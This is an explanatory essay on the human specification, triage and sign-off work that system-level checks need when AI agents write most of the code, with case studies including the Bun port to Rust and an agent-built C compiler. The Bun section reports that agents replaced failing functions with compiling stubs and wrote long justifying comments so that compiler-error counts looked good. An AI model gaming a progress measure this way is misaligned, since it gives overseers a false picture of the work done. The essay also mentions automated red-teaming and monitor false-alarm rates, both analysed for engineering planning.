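# How much human judgment whole-system checks need when AI builds most of the system

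## The five checks and the three human tasks in each

A whole-system check is a test or review of how a finished program, service or AI model behaves, or of how its parts fit together. In ordinary code review, by contrast, a colleague reads each change before it is added to the product. Software teams have long used both, but coding agents (AI systems that write and edit programs with little supervision) can now produce changes faster than people can read them. A team in that position has to rely mostly on whole-system checks.

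Reading every change quickly becomes impractical as agents write more code. Suppose a program has 40,000 lines and a careful reader covers 200 lines an hour, a speed assumed for illustration. One full reading takes 200 hours, or five working weeks. If agents rewrite a tenth of the program every day, each day's changes take 20 hours to read, which is full-time work for two and a half people. Ten times the output would need 25 people. The changes may also be longer than necessary. In the position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that agents' fixes were consistently longer than the reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

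### Faults that no single piece reveals

More readers would not solve the whole problem, because some of what people want from an artifact depends on how its parts work together. For example, "the service never loses a file" depends on the combined behavior of the code that writes data, the code that recovers after a crash and the code that frees disk space. Engineers call this a system-level property.

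Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, describe a fault of this kind in ShardStore, a program of over 40,000 lines that keeps customers' data on disk inside Amazon's S3 storage service. ShardStore writes data in chunks. Each chunk opens with a two-byte marker and carries the same random identifier at both ends, so that a damaged chunk gives itself away when the two copies disagree. The fault needed the following sequence:

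1. ShardStore writes a chunk whose closing identifier runs a couple of bytes over the end of a disk page.
2. A crash destroys the second page and spares the first. This is harmless so far, since ShardStore had not yet counted the chunk as saved.
3. After the restart, ShardStore writes a new chunk at the start of the second page and does count it as saved.
4. A clean-up task scans the disk for chunks still in use. By bad luck, the new chunk's opening marker is identical to the bytes that the old chunk lost, so the old chunk looks whole. The task steps over it, and over the start of the new chunk with it.
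5. The task frees the space, and the saved data is gone.

To find the fault by reading the clean-up code, somebody would have had to imagine the page boundary, the badly timed crash and the coincidence of bytes together. Random tests found the sequence on the developer's own machine, before the change went to review. The fault was less serious than it sounds, because S3 keeps copies on several machines and no customer loses a file when one copy is lost. The tests could find it only because somebody had already written down that data counted as saved must still be readable after a crash.

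### The five checks

A hypothetical small company runs a service that stores customers' files and copies them to several machines. The service also has an AI chat assistant that finds and summarises a customer's own files. AI agents write most of the code. The company has five whole-system checks to choose from.

Property tests check a property, which is a statement that should hold for every valid input, such as "a downloaded file is identical to the one uploaded". A tool generates thousands of random sequences of uploads, downloads, deletions and crashes, and looks for one that makes the property false.

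Fuzzing runs a piece of code on random or malformed input and checks for crashes and memory errors. The company might fuzz the code that unpacks uploaded archives, using a fuzz harness, a small program that passes the generated input to that code. Bornholt and colleagues describe property testing as an extension of fuzzing that adds correctness properties and structured inputs. Plain fuzzing doesn't require anyone to specify the correct output.

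In a design review, people study the plan of the whole system, including where copies of files are stored, which component may delete a file, and what happens when a machine fails during an upload. They may never read the code.

Red-teaming means attacking the artifact on purpose. In the automated form, one model writes thousands of attempts to get the assistant to reveal another customer's files, and a second model, the grader, reads the replies and decides which attempts succeeded.

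Staged deployment releases a new version to a small share of users or machines, known as the canary, and widens the release only while measurements such as the rate of failed downloads stay acceptable. It checks things that the other checks don't. For example, the ShardStore team left availability and speed out of its property tests because S3 already checked both with load tests and monitored, staggered releases.

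### Specification, interpretation and sign-off

All five checks can run largely by machine, but each still needs people for three tasks, which are specification, interpretation and sign-off. Specification is stating what the artifact must and must not do, and the word also refers to the statement itself. Interpretation is deciding what a check's results mean. It includes triage, which is sorting the check's findings, or suspected faults, into real, false, duplicate, serious and minor. Sign-off is an accountable person's decision that the evidence is good enough to release the artifact.

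| Check | Specification | Interpretation | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property tests | Choose the properties and the kinds of input to generate | Decide whether the program or the property is wrong | Accept the properties that nobody wrote and the states that no test reached |
| Fuzzing | Choose which code to attack, and what counts as a fault besides a crash | Triage the crashes | Accept the findings left unfixed |
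| Design review | State what the design must guarantee, and under which failures | Decide whether an objection sinks the design | Approve the design with its known risks |
| Red-teaming | Define harm and the attackers to imitate | Check the grader's verdicts and rate their severity | Accept the attacks that still succeed |
| Staged deployment | Choose the metrics, the stages and the stopping limits | Decide whether the release caused a bad number | Widen, hold or withdraw the release |

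A failed test needs interpretation, because the mistake may be in the test's model of correct behaviour rather than in the system. *Mysteries of Dropbox* (Hughes, Pierce and colleagues, 2016) describes property tests of Dropbox, the file-synchronisation service. The researchers wrote a model of how such a service should treat a single file shared between several computers, then had a tool generate random reads and writes. The tests failed immediately. Two computers had written the same text without having seen each other's version, and Dropbox had not created the conflict file that the model required. The researchers decided that Dropbox was right and changed the model. In another failure, one computer deleted the file while another wrote to it, and Dropbox kept the new text and dropped the deletion. That seemed sensible too, so they changed the model again.

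People judged other failures to be real faults. Deleted files reappeared. In one test, a new version of the file never reached the second computer, and a further write there would have erased it permanently. The tool reported both these faults and the sensible design choices as mismatches between the model and the program. People told them apart by asking what a user would want.

Someone still had to judge how serious the faults were. Dropbox's engineers reproduced them and pointed out that data loss required both a local edit within the same second as the remote change and a new file of exactly the same size as the old one. They did not believe this had happened outside the laboratory, but they set about fixing the problem anyway. Another company could have decided, given the same facts, not to fix it.

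Sign-off means accepting the risk of whatever the checks did not cover. The ShardStore team routinely ran tens of millions of random test sequences before each deployment, and tested crashes and simultaneous operations separately. It did not test crashes during simultaneous operations because it had found no effective automated way to do so. Every release therefore meant accepting that gap, and passing more tests could not establish whether the gap was acceptable.

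### The oracle problem

Judging whether an artifact handled its test inputs correctly is harder than generating those inputs. Whatever supplies that verdict is called an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the problem across 694 publications.

They define an oracle as a partial function D, which takes a record *a* of what the tester did and how the system responded, and returns true (acceptable) or false. "Partial" means that for some records D gives no verdict at all. To judge D they compare it with G, an imaginary oracle that is always right:

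- D is sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*): everything that D accepts is in fact correct.
- D is complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*): D accepts everything that is in fact correct.

In general, no real oracle is both sound and complete, so choosing one means deciding whether to accept an unsound oracle, which misses some faults, or an incomplete one, which raises false alarms that people then have to triage.

A specified oracle comes from an explicit statement of correct behaviour. ShardStore's tests use reference models, which are simple programs that behave as the real one should. For example, the model for the on-disk index is an in-memory lookup table, and the tests check that the two agree after every operation.

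Testers use derived oracles when nobody has written such a statement or when it is out of date. They check the output against an earlier version, an independently written second program, the documentation, or a known relation between outputs. A tester who doesn't know the value of e^0.3 can still check that e^0.3 × e^−0.3 comes to 1. In the file service, a search of all folders should never return fewer files than the same search of one folder. But derived oracles can inherit mistakes. If the old version lost files, a test that treats it as correct will fail a new version that keeps them.

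Some tools observe a program as it runs and propose rules based on whatever held every time, leaving people to reject the incorrect ones. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants misclassified half of the incorrect rules that one such tool, Daikon, had inferred from a set of Java programs. The experiment predates today's AI models, but developers do the same job when an agent proposes the tests, because they must judge a machine's guesses about what a program should do.

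An implicit oracle relies on knowledge that holds for nearly any program, such as the fact that crashes, deadlocks and memory leaks are almost always faults. Fuzzing can therefore run at enormous scale with very little specification. But the oracle is unsound, because it can accept incorrect behaviour. If the file service gave one customer another customer's tax return without crashing, a crash detector would accept the result.

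When none of these works, a person has to act as the oracle. Barr and colleagues divide the human effort into writing oracles and evaluating outcomes, which correspond closely to specification and interpretation. Researchers had given this case the least attention. Of the 694 publications, 317 concerned specified oracles, 245 derived oracles and 76 implicit oracles, while 56 dealt with having no automated oracle at all. Some ways to reduce the human effort are simple. In one set of case studies, people judged test results faster and more accurately when the random text in the tests looked like real words.

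Good engineering does not eliminate the problem. Bornholt and colleagues left disk-full conditions out of their property tests because they had no oracle for them. Any storage system uses some space beyond the data it stores, and they had no practical way to calculate how much was normal. If a test ran out of space, they could not tell whether the system had leaked space or the test had tried to store too much data.

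### What people need and what the specification covers

An oracle can at best compare the artifact with its specification. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) explains why an artifact can fully meet its specification and still not give the people who asked for it what they wanted. The paper distinguishes the requirement, an effect somebody wants in the world, from the specification, which describes only what the machine does at its boundary with the world.

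Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, and wants everybody who has paid to be able to enter. The software, however, receives no signal when a visitor enters. It receives one when a coin drops and another when somebody pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the mechanism. A usable specification can mention only those events. Facts about turnstiles bridge the gap: nobody gets in without first pushing the barrier, and a locked barrier will not move. The argument for the whole system then has the form

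specification + facts about the world ⇒ requirement

and it can fail in the middle term. If visitors can climb over the barrier, the software may be flawless and the zoo still loses money.

Somebody also has to choose the requirement itself, which means deciding how far the problem extends. Jackson and Zave ask, half in jest, whether the real requirement might be the zoo's profitability, in which case the developers could recommend selling the land. Looking back on the pair's later paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), Zave writes that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

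The file service has the same gap. Suppose its specification allows data to disappear only after a delete command, much as ShardStore's does. If a customer accidentally deletes a year of photographs, the service has still met its specification, and every property test passes. The customer perhaps needed a thirty-day recycle bin. Random testing won't reveal that need, but a design reviewer who has once lost photographs might think of it, and customers might complain about the lack of one during a staged deployment.

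### Does the human work grow, stay level or move?

When AI multiplies the amount of code, the human work in these checks could grow in proportion, if ten times the code brings ten times the findings and each finding takes as long to sort as before. It could stay roughly level, if people keep checking the same properties however much code there is. Or it could shift from reading code to writing specifications.

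ShardStore gives some support to the hope that human work stays level as a system grows. Its reference models are roughly 400 lines, or 1% of the 40,000-line implementation. Together with the property definitions and test code, they make up around an eighth of the code base. A property like "downloads match uploads" doesn't get longer when the code behind it doubles.

Others expect the work to move. Wang and colleagues point out that when an AI writes both the code and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and users must check whether the tests capture what they meant. They call this "a lateral shift, not reduction" in mental effort. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* goes further and describes specification inversion, where proving a messy real-world application entirely correct first requires a complete formal specification that is often harder and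 takes longer to write than the application.

The figures of one per cent and "longer than the application" can both be true because they describe checks with different goals. ShardStore's models are short partly because they leave out things such as most disk errors and running out of space, while a proof of total correctness must cover everything that matters. How much people must write therefore depends on how much they are willing to leave out, which is a sign-off decision made early.

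It also matters who can do the writing. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said in a blog post about the same project that specifications are often large and complex and need experts to write them. But by the time of the ShardStore paper, the ordinary engineering team had written 18% of the reference models and test code, building on specialists' earlier work. All of these figures come from a program that people wrote at human speed. Whether they carry over to agents depends largely on whether the list of things people want from an artifact grows with its code or stays about the same length.

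## Estimating the human hours before choosing checks

A team can estimate how much human time its checks will take before it commits to any of them:

human hours = (requirements × hours to specify each) + (findings that reach a person × hours to judge each) + (release decisions × hours per decision)

The three terms of the estimate cover specification, interpretation and sign-off. Specification covers requirements such as "a deleted file disappears from every machine". The interpretation term excludes anything a tool settles without a person. If a tool merges 900 crashes with the same cause into one report, a person has one finding to judge.

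A short trial supplies the numbers:

1. Choose a period, such as a twelve-week quarter, and list the requirements that are new or have changed.
2. Specify three or four of them completely and time the work.
3. Run each candidate check for a few days. Count the findings that reach a person, and time how long people take to settle about 30 of them, including the slow ones.
4. Count the release decisions due in the period and time one.
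5. Multiply, add, and compare the total with the hours the team has. Then repeat the sum for ten times the output.

The list leaves out old requirements because their tests already exist. *Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026) treats recurring agent tasks the same way. A person plans the task once, and afterwards does only the maintenance needed as the surroundings change.

Error rates need to be converted into counts, because a low rate can still mean a lot of work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. That monitor would raise one false alarm over 100 harmless actions and 10,000 over a million. At half an hour each, 10,000 false alarms would take 5,000 hours.

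### Two kinds of growth

Suppose, for illustration, that the file-storage company has 50 requirements this quarter at 4 hours each, 400 findings at half an hour each, and 10 release decisions at 4 hours each. The total is 440 hours, a little less than what one person works in twelve weeks.

Output can then grow tenfold in two ways. Agents might write ten times as much code for the same 50 requirements, by rewriting components repeatedly or at greater length. Or they might build ten times as many distinct features, such as shared folders, comments and version history, and somebody has to say how each should behave. The table assumes that findings rise in proportion to code, and that ten times the features also means ten times the release decisions. The filter is a tool that removes nine in ten findings before a person sees them.

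| Case | Specifying | Judging findings | Deciding releases | Total hours | Share spent specifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 200 | 200 | 40 | 440 | 45% |
| Ten times the code, same requirements | 200 | 2,000 | 40 | 2,240 | 9% |
| The same, with the filter | 200 | 200 | 40 | 440 | 45% |
| Ten times the features | 2,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 4,400 | 45% |
| The same, with the filter | 2,000 | 200 | 400 | 2,600 | 77% |

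If only the code grows, a good enough filter brings the number of people the company needs back to its original level, but if the features grow too, the company still needs more than five people with the same filter. Those people spend most of their time writing specifications, so the company would gain more from faster ways to write them than from a better filter.

Real projects probably fall between these cases. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, reports about four times as much code for 10% more delivered value, which suggests that code can grow much faster than the number of requirements. Delivered value doesn't directly measure that number, though, so a team should count its own requirements.

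Ten times the features could also take more than ten times as many hours to specify, because requirements conflict. For example, somebody has to reconcile "a deleted file disappears from every machine" with "customers can recover a deleted file for thirty days". Fifty requirements make 1,225 pairs, and 500 make 124,750. Most of these pairs are unrelated, but somebody has to notice the related ones.

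A team also can't reliably save hours by specifying less. Loosmore's model assumes that each task requires a certain amount of information from a person, who supplies it while planning, answering the agent's questions or reviewing the result. If nobody at the file service has said what should happen when two people edit a file at once, each failed test of that behavior starts a discussion of what the company wants, and the finding takes two hours instead of half an hour. Loosmore has not measured how much later work early specification saves, and leaves open when it reduces the total.

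### The ceiling on speed-up

Amdahl's law explains why much faster agents may not make the whole project much faster. The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. He argued that even if designers halved that share, adding processors could make a machine no more than five to seven times as fast as a sequential one.

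For a project, let *h* be the share of the original time that goes on human work which does not get faster, and let agents do everything else *s* times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

and as *s* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/*h*. Suppose the file service's quarter used to take 2,200 hours, of which 1,760 went on writing code and 440 on specifying, judging and deciding. The human share is 20%, so the ceiling is five. Agents that write code 20 times faster cut the total to 528 hours, a speed-up of 4.2. Making them faster still gains very little. Cutting the findings that reach people from 400 to 40 would reduce the human work to 260 hours and raise the ceiling to about 8.5.

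The maximum speedup is much lower when writing was only a small part of the job. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, a paper on chip design, Wang (2026) considers a case where generating the design takes 20% of the time. A generator 20 times faster then speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.235, and an infinitely fast one by 1.25. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but one engineer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said manual review took three to four times as long as generation, which would give a similar split. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that code review limited how much agents' coding gains increased software firms' output.

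The formula assumes that no work overlaps. In practice, people can judge yesterday's findings while agents write today's code, which shortens the calendar time but not the human hours. Agents can also speed up the human work, for example by reducing a crash to the smallest input that reproduces it. In that case, *h* should include only the human work that remains.

A standard reply to Amdahl is that people with faster machines take on bigger problems. Gustafson, in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 on 1,024 processors for programs whose sequential share was 0.4 to 0.8%. For a problem of fixed size, Amdahl's formula would have capped the speed-up at about 200. Gustafson's team had enlarged the problems to suit the machine, and the sequential part had not grown with them. Similarly, the human part can stay the same size when there is ten times the code for the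 same requirements, provided a filter limits the number of findings, but it grows when there are ten times the features.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a pessimistic model of how human effort grows with the size of a task. It treats a task as a series of decisions. A fixed fraction of them are new to the agent, and for those a person must say what is wanted. Human effort is the sum of specifying, verifying, correcting and dividing up the task, and each of these grows in proportion to the number of decisions. In simulations with 30% of decisions new, a weaker agent needed 0.84 units of human effort per decision and a stronger one needed 0.36. Doubling the size of the task roughly doubled the human effort for both agents.

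Liang acknowledges that this proportionality comes from the assumptions and calls it "essentially bookkeeping". Automatic checks can keep verification work from growing in proportion, but specification work still grows with the number of new decisions, as the last row of the table shows. The most doubtful assumption is that decisions are independent, since a single rule, such as "saved data must survive a crash", settles thousands of smaller choices in the code. Liang accepts that such rules could cut specification work by a large factor, but expects it to keep growing almost in proportion to the task. For the file service, counting requirements is therefore a better way to estimate specification work than counting lines of code.

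### Why a review queue fails suddenly

A quarterly total can look affordable while findings are already piling up. Suppose one person spends half of every week judging findings, at half an hour each, and so gets through 40 a week. The load is the number of arrivals divided by that capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to scarce human reviewers:

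average wait = load/(1 − load) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × average time per task

Here *c* measures how much the time per task varies (its standard deviation divided by its mean). If *c* is 1, the middle factor is 1. The last factor is a fortieth of a week, or one hour of a 40-hour week.

With 30 arrivals a week, the load is 0.75, the first factor is 3, and a finding waits three working hours on average. With 38 arrivals, the load is 0.95, the first factor is 19, and the average wait is 19 working hours, or more than two working days. Arrivals rise by about a quarter, but the wait becomes about six times as long because findings come in clumps and a reviewer with little slack has little time to catch up between them.

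If 40 or more findings arrive each week, the queue never settles at a steady length. At 60 a week, the reviewer falls 20 further behind each week, so after ten weeks 200 findings are waiting and a new one will wait five weeks for review. The 400 findings in the illustration come to about 33 a week, which this reviewer can manage. Ten times as much code would bring about 333 a week, far more than the reviewer could handle.

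The variation in human time per task matters as well as the average. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour of human attention by hand and 51 minutes with AI help, but 15% of the AI drafts contain errors that escape review and come back as long repairs. Tasks then wait longer with AI than without it, unless the manual team was already more than about 76% loaded. They advise measuring the average time, its variability and the current load before deployment. A triage team should do the same, because findings that average half an hour can include some that take ten minutes and others that take two days.

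The queue can also stay short because people are checking less. In the same model, reviewers examine a draft only if its chance of error exceeds a threshold, which rises as their time becomes scarcer. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in one calculation, the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%, so a draft with a 30% chance of error would go through unexamined. This is a theoretical prediction that assumes reviewers weigh tradeoffs rationally, but it is still a good reason for a team to track minutes spent per finding as well as queue length.

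### When the hours run out

With 60 findings a week and capacity to review 40, the company could assign a second reviewer. That would bring the load down to 75%, but it would reach 100% once arrivals grew by a third. Hiring can't keep up with steady growth for long, and if capacity is fixed, people review a shrinking share of the work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in high-loss domains, derives that if demand doubles every year while capacity stays fixed, the share people can review must halve every year.

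A filter discards findings it classes as false before anyone reads them, so the company misses any real faults among them. Suppose 200 of 4,000 findings are real, and the filter passes on 400, including 180 of the real ones. The 3,600 discards then contain 20 real faults. Jarmak recommends that people sample the cases a monitor did not flag, to estimate what it misses. But a random sample of 100 discards would take 50 hours to judge and would more often than not contain none of the 20. This is why Jarmak also wants the sample to include the kinds of case where the monitor is most likely to fail. Wang adds that a cheap filter must not silently replace a mandatory final check.

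Sampling the findings themselves means judging a random 40 of the 60. If four are real, about two more are probably among the 20 that nobody read. The team then knows roughly how many faults it is leaving in, but not which ones. Sampling may be enough to estimate a grader's error rate, but it is a poor way to find a single serious fault, such as one that deletes customers' files.

Ranking puts the findings that look most serious first. Some evidence supports concentrating attention this way. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which sending people only selected cases improved detection by about 15% over spreading the same effort across all cases. The experiment concerned AI agents misbehaving covertly, so the figure may not apply to software faults. Ranking also relies on guessing how serious a finding is before anyone has investigated it. A fault that destroys data may rank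 low because it occurs only with unlikely timing, and with 20 findings left over each week, people may never read the bottom third.

Slowing production lets reviewers see every finding. Wang borrows the idea of backpressure from hardware, where an overloaded stage makes the stage before it slow down. If findings rise in proportion to code, reducing them from 60 to a comfortable 32 a week means cutting the agents' output by nearly half. The company loses much of the speed it adopted agents for, but it can limit the loss by slowing work only on the components that produce the most findings.

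The last choice is to release with findings unread and accept the risk of not knowing what they contain. This takes almost no human hours. Whoever signs off needs to know which components the unread findings came from, as well as how many there are. Twenty unread crash reports might be tolerable if they came from the code that draws thumbnails, but if they came from the code that frees disk space, they could include the loss of a customer's files.

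## Using an existing program or test suite as the specification

Specifying a system takes the fewest human hours when someone has already decided what it should do. Rewriting the file service's storage code in another language, for example, doesn't require anyone to decide what should happen when two people edit a file at once, because the new program should do whatever the old one does.

### Differential testing

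Differential testing gives two programs the same input and reports any difference between their outputs. McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998) presents it as a form of random testing. A generator can supply as many inputs as the machines can run, and nobody has to work out the correct output for any of them. The second program may be a rival product or another version of the first. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes how Google's engineers compare two versions of their own software this way.

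The method has found many faults in compilers, the programs that turn source code into processor instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs, and in three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning. The trusted program can therefore be the one at fault, so when two programs disagree, a person has to decide which is wrong. A third compiler helps, since two that agree are more likely to be right than the one that doesn't. But the test can't detect a mistake that all the compilers make.

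The number of false alarms depends heavily on the inputs. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes tests of a compiler for machine-learning chips in which early runs produced far more false alarms than real bugs. Some random inputs were invalid, such as negative numbers for a square root. Other tests added the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and so the last digits. Even a 5% false-positive rate made engineers ignore later alerts. The team put as much work into valid inputs and an accurate reference as into the fuzzers.

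According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), an undergraduate adapted the program generator Csmith to OpenCL, a language for graphics chips, and the adapted tool found more than 50 compiler bugs with no false alarms. Csmith avoids constructs whose result the C standard leaves open, so its programs should give the same result with any two correct compilers. Because its designers had built this restriction into the generator, nobody had to check each finding for ambiguous input.

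The file service would need similar rules. If both versions stamp each upload with the current time, 10,000 comparisons could give 10,000 differences, and one rule that ignores timestamps would remove them all. But a rule that ignores the order of files in a folder would also hide a sorting bug in the new version.

### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The main account is *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Sumner (2026). Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the Claude models that did the translation, so the account is not independent.

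The port from Zig to Rust was meant to reduce memory bugs. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves, and Bun kept leaking memory or crashing because its code released some memory too early, twice or not at all. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Its developers had written the tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked whatever language Bun itself used. On Linux the suite made 1,386,826 assertions, or individual checks of a result, across 60,624 tests. The work went as follows:

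1. Sumner and Claude wrote a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory.
2. Agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 agents at a time translated the rest. Two reviewing agents looked for faults in each piece of work, and another agent applied the corrections.
4. Agents cleared about 16,000 compiler errors.
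5. Agents ran the tests and fixed what failed. Two days after the first run on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

Eleven days after the start, the whole test suite passed on all six platforms and Sumner merged the new code into Bun's main version. Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

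The tests contained expected results that developers had already judged correct, and the agents could consult the Zig code for everything else. Nobody fed random inputs to both versions and compared the results, so this was not differential testing in the strict sense.

The merge added just over a million lines. At the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier, one person would need about 5,000 hours to read them. Sumner's own work was much smaller:

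- about three hours of discussion to produce the porting guide, and a read through the guide and the memory table afterwards
- two design decisions, which were to port everything at once and to keep the Rust as close to the Zig as possible
- monitoring for most of the 11 days, which meant reading the agents' output and editing their instructions when something went wrong
- reading a lot of the Rust side by side with the Zig, and checking that the reviewing agents caught real discrepancies
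- confirming that the tests were running and not being skipped, trying commands by hand, and deciding to merge

Sumner gives a time only for the guide, not for the monitoring. If the monitoring took eight hours a day for 11 days, it took 88 hours, nearly thirty times as long as the guide. The existing suite had removed most of the specification work, but somebody still had to interpret what the agents were doing.

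When Sumner asked the agents to get all the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but don't do the functions' work. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Anyone watching only the number of compiler errors would have seen good progress. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the stubs and comments stopped. Because Sumner corrected the instructions and left the code to the agents, the effort required of Sumner didn't depend on the number of stubs.

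The passing tests also led to the decision to merge. Heise's *AI Porting* reports that Sumner told critics on 5 May there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". The code was merged nine days later. Sumner attributes the change of mind to the rising share of passing tests and to how closely the Rust code matched the Zig.

### What the million assertions missed

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the port and then broke. Bun's team fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently:

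- One line of Zig checked a condition and, in doing so, also added a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a page during development. Rust removes that kind of check from release builds, so the file never reached the list and refreshing failed in some projects. Debug builds worked.
- Given UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes, the old Bun ignored the last byte and the new one crashed.
- An agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the Zig code used a much larger number. The limit on stored filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached it.

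The old program's behavior determined the right answer in all three cases, but the tests did not cover them. Running both versions on odd-length files and very large projects would probably have exposed the second and third cases without anyone having to write down the expected answers. A team that still has the old program should therefore keep it running as a reference after the tests pass.

Copying the old program can reproduce its bugs. The lower filename limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had carried over from the Zig code. Comparing the two files line by line would not have revealed the error, because both files contained it.

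After the merge, the team added checks that don't depend on the old Bun being right. An Anthropic tool did 11 rounds of security review. Fuzzers ran Bun's parsers, the parts that read structured text, 100 billion times. Claude wrote a fix for each bug the fuzzers found, and people reviewed the fixes. The review took little time because there were only about 15 fixes.

### The dispute over the evidence

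Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, was glad to see Bun move to Rust, but he published a critical reply the day after Sumner's account appeared. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anybody should trust a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version to catch the faults in a million new lines of code.

Part of the answer is that the suite only had to show that the new Bun behaved like the old one. The old one's memory bugs were a separate problem, which Rust's compiler was supposed to reduce. But Kelley is right that gaps in a test suite remain when the code is ported to another language, and the tests missed the 19 regressions because of those gaps. Kelley also disputes Sumner's statement that the team had fuzzed the Zig version around the clock, and recalls Bun's developers saying on calls that they fuzzed nothing. Neither post includes records that would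 settle this.

Passing the suite is weak evidence of memory safety, which was the point of the port. Rust lets programmers mark a block of code "unsafe", which allows operations that the compiler can't check for safety. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI produced a week after the merge, counted 13,365 such blocks. It estimated that safe code could replace about 9,300 of them and flagged some functions that the port had wrongly labelled safe. A critical blog post, *slopcoding at 90k github stars*, compared Bun with Deno, a rival written in Rust, and estimated that Deno has roughly 3,000 unsafe blocks in 450,000 lines. By that comparison, Bun has about twice as many unsafe blocks per line. This is a little unfair to Bun, because Deno keeps its connection to a C++ engine in a separate package.

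Zig has no "unsafe" label, and any line of the old code might have mishandled memory, so the count does not show that the port was less safe than the original. The labels also make human reading more practical. In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were inside unsafe blocks. At 200 lines an hour, reading those lines would take 135 hours, compared with 3,900 hours for the whole program. A reader would also need to look at some of the surrounding code, but one person could still finish in a couple of months.

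Some evidence came from outside Anthropic. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, had run into memory leaks in the old Bun and a fault that left database connections dead after a pause. It tested the port for the same problems and found that both were gone.

The first stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, following a gradual rollout. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a developer who uses Bun, complained about the wait and counted more than 5,000 proposed changes still open. The release also contained many new features, so checking the port can't account for all of the delay. Still, the "11 days" covers only the time to pass the tests, so a team planning a similar port should allow much longer before release.

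### GCC as a reference for a new compiler

A reference can also help when there is no old code to translate. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch in early 2026, without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could build Linux.

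While the agents were working on separate tests, each could take a different failure. Linux's core, the kernel, was harder because it either worked or didn't. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got round this with GCC, an established open-source compiler:

1. A script picks most of the kernel's files at random and compiles them with GCC. The new compiler handles the rest.
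2. The script combines the results into one kernel and tests whether it works.
3. If it works, the files in the new compiler's share are not causing the failure.
4. If it fails, the script gives some of those files back to GCC and tries again, which narrows down the suspects.
5. An agent fixes the fault behind its own set of files while other agents work on different sets.

Suppose the new compiler compiles 64 of the files and mishandles exactly one. Halving the set of possible files with each build finds the faulty one in six further builds, without a person inspecting any of them. Some files failed only in combination with another file, and finding those pairs required another search technique. The method works because files compiled by the two compilers can be combined in one kernel. The file service could use the same method on storage code only if the old and new components could read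 each other's data.

Carlini could rely on GCC to locate faults, but still put most of the effort into the tests and the environment around the agents. Agents work to pass the tests, so a flawed test leads them to solve the wrong problem. Carlini looked for good test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks on every change. To suit the agents, the tests printed only a few lines, because long output fills up a model's working memory, and had a quick mode that ran 1% or 10% of the cases, because agents would otherwise spend hours on testing.

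The compiler's 99% pass rate was a poor guide to how it would handle unfamiliar programs. Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's designers, reported that it produced wrong code for 14 of 101 random programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from a similar generator. Agents had spent two weeks fixing the bugs revealed by the known tests, which did not include these programs.

Random tests can become familiar in the same way. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) compares another AI-built compiler with Clang, a major open-source compiler, on 100 Csmith programs. The new compiler got six wrong, and fixes in three areas corrected all six. The later runs reused the same 100 programs, so they confirm the fixes but don't show how often the compiler would fail on new ones. Generating another hundred takes almost no effort, and a team should do it before quoting a pass rate.

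### What a reference leaves open

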